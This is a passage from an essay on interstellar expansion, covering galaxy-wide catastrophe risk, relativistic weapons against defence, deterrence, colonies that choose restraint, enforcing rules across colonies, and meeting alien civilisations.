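JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, extends the worry to the whole galaxy. Some catastrophes, such as runaway self-copying machines, might spread from star to star. If a billion colonies each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting one, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be 63%. Even distant colonies that had exercised restraint would then face ruin along with the rest. The calculation shows only how quickly tiny risks add up, because nobody knows whether such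 catastrophes are possible.

### Attack and defence between stars

Any fast starship can serve as a weapon. The table combines Korhonen's figures for the energy of a 1,000-kilogram object with the longest warning a target 10 light-years away could get, measured from seeing the launch to being hit. For comparison, all the world's nuclear weapons have a combined yield of about 6.5 gigatons.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy in gigatons of TNT | Longest possible warning |
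|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 90 years |
| 50% | 3.3 | 10 years |
| 75% | 11 | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 131 | 37 days |

A defender who misses the launch gets far less time. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect an uncrewed starship approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers ships so fast that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than on a planet. A signal sent when such a ship was a light-year away would arrive 0.15 seconds before it. But the crew would also see the target's history speeded up. They could watch hunter-gatherers become a spacefaring civilisation in less than a year on board, and so might arrive to find a rival that did not exist when they set out.

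People who expect defence to win point out that a defender does not have to destroy a missile, because a small push while it is still far away will make it miss. Lasers give no warning, but an attacker 10 light-years away has to aim using information that will be 20 years old when the beam arrives. A planet's position is easy to predict that far ahead, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere. The delays between galaxies millions of light-years apart are so long that a prepared defender would have an enormous advantage. The two sides would be more evenly matched between neighbouring stars.

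Conquest is also much harder than destruction, because an invader has to stop at its target, while a missile can hit it at full speed. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion-powered ship travelling at 87% of light speed needs about 64,000 kilograms of launch mass for every kilogram it brings to rest, unless it can brake without rockets. The invaders must then fight defenders who have the industry of a whole planetary system behind them. An attacker might therefore be able to destroy a colony but never occupy it.

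Korhonen thinks the threat of retaliation would discourage even this. The attacker cannot be sure of destroying every ship and outpost, and its information about them is already old when it launches its missiles. Unlike nuclear powers, the victim does not need to keep its forces on alert, because a counterattack that takes decades to arrive can be prepared slowly. The threat would not deter an attacker that does not care about its losses, and it may not deter an attack on a single planet with no forces elsewhere.

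Much of the case for defence assumes that both sides have the best physically possible technology. A colony that had chosen to live simply on one planet might lack the telescopes, lasers and mobile habitats it would need to defend itself. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people predict that defence will win in space, and his doubt seems reasonable, since nobody has built any of these weapons.

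### Holding territory without expanding

If defence is stronger than attack, a restrained colony can keep what it has. Sandberg suggests that it might not need to win a battle. A civilisation able to convert matter into energy could threaten to burn up its own resources, so that an invader would use up more than it gained. The threat would not deter an invader that wanted to destroy the colony.

The colony could still lose nearly everything it had not yet claimed. If it held 1,000 stars and its rivals took the rest of the galaxy, it would have about a hundred-millionth of the galaxy's stars. *The Great Filter* likewise argues that colonists who choose not to replicate become outnumbered without anyone attacking them. If the colony had hoped to keep a dangerous technology out of most of the galaxy, it would have failed.

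If offence has the advantage over defence, the colony has to arm or find a protector. An ally 10 light-years away would learn of an attack after 10 years and need another 20 to send help at half the speed of light. The ally would have to station forces at the colony beforehand, which would make the colony dependent on them. A promise from the ally to retaliate would be more practical, because it can deter an attack even if the response comes late. The colony could also keep a few missiles while forgoing, say, genetic engineering or advanced AI, provided the missiles could work without them.

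Living on one planet could make a restrained society dangerous as well as vulnerable. Korhonen suggests that the most threatening civilisation may be one that will not or cannot settle other systems but can send weapons to them. Since one strike could destroy it, its leaders might be tempted to attack first. A society that refuses to expand could reassure itself and its neighbours by hiding enough of its forces in deep space to survive an attack.

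### Rules set before departure

Sandberg warns that coordination becomes unenforceable over large distances, so bad or missing rules could lead to major waste unless someone fixes them before the colonies lose contact. Existing law offers little to build on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory on the Moon or other celestial bodies, but since 2015 American law has allowed companies to own what they extract there.

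Teaching colonists a rule would probably not be enough to preserve it, since the kibbutzim could not pass on their founders' ideals even to children living among them. Machines might preserve a rule better. A computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors, and a colony's factories could be programmed not to make forbidden equipment. But the colonists might eventually build other factories without that restriction.

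Long journeys would help a rule survive by reducing the number of times it has to pass from one colony to the next. If each new colony had a 0.1% chance of dropping the rule, it would have a 99% chance of surviving a chain of ten colonies but only a 37% chance of surviving a chain of 1,000. Neighbouring colonies could also enforce the rule on one another. Colonies 10 light-years apart could respond to a breach in about 30 years, while Earth would need about 150 years to respond to one 50 light-years away.

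A rule that slowed expansion would have to bind everyone who left, because in Hanson's model one unbound lineage could take over the frontier. Binding everyone would require a dominant enforcer or a nearly universal agreement at the time of departure. If the rule then maintained itself, the enforcer would not have to last as long as the colonies, but the effects of its mistakes might last that long.

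### Meeting an unrestrained alien civilisation

Rules made on Earth cannot bind a civilisation that began somewhere else. After Carlsmith's 2025 talk, a questioner asked whether a society that limited competition to protect what it valued would lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that if such a society met a fully developed civilisation devoted to power, it would lose or get drawn into a wasteful arms race. But if defenders have the advantage over attackers between galaxies, the restrained society might lose only the territory it had not reached first.

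Carlsmith doubts that humanity is likely to meet expanding aliens. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no sign of them is that life is extremely rare and the universe is very large, so there may be nobody else within reach. He knows of more elaborate arguments that we will eventually meet them, but trusts those less.

Korhonen adds that a hostile civilisation a billion years old would have had time to place automated weapons in most of the galaxy's planetary systems. Waiting for humanity to develop technology before attacking would be a poor strategy. The Earth's survival is therefore some evidence that no such civilisation is nearby, but the evidence is weak because nobody would be here to consider it if one had attacked.

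If civilisations are rare enough, the expansion of the universe will keep them from ever meeting. In roughly 100 billion years, it will also have moved separate clusters of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A restrained civilisation that still held its own cluster by then would face no outside rivals.
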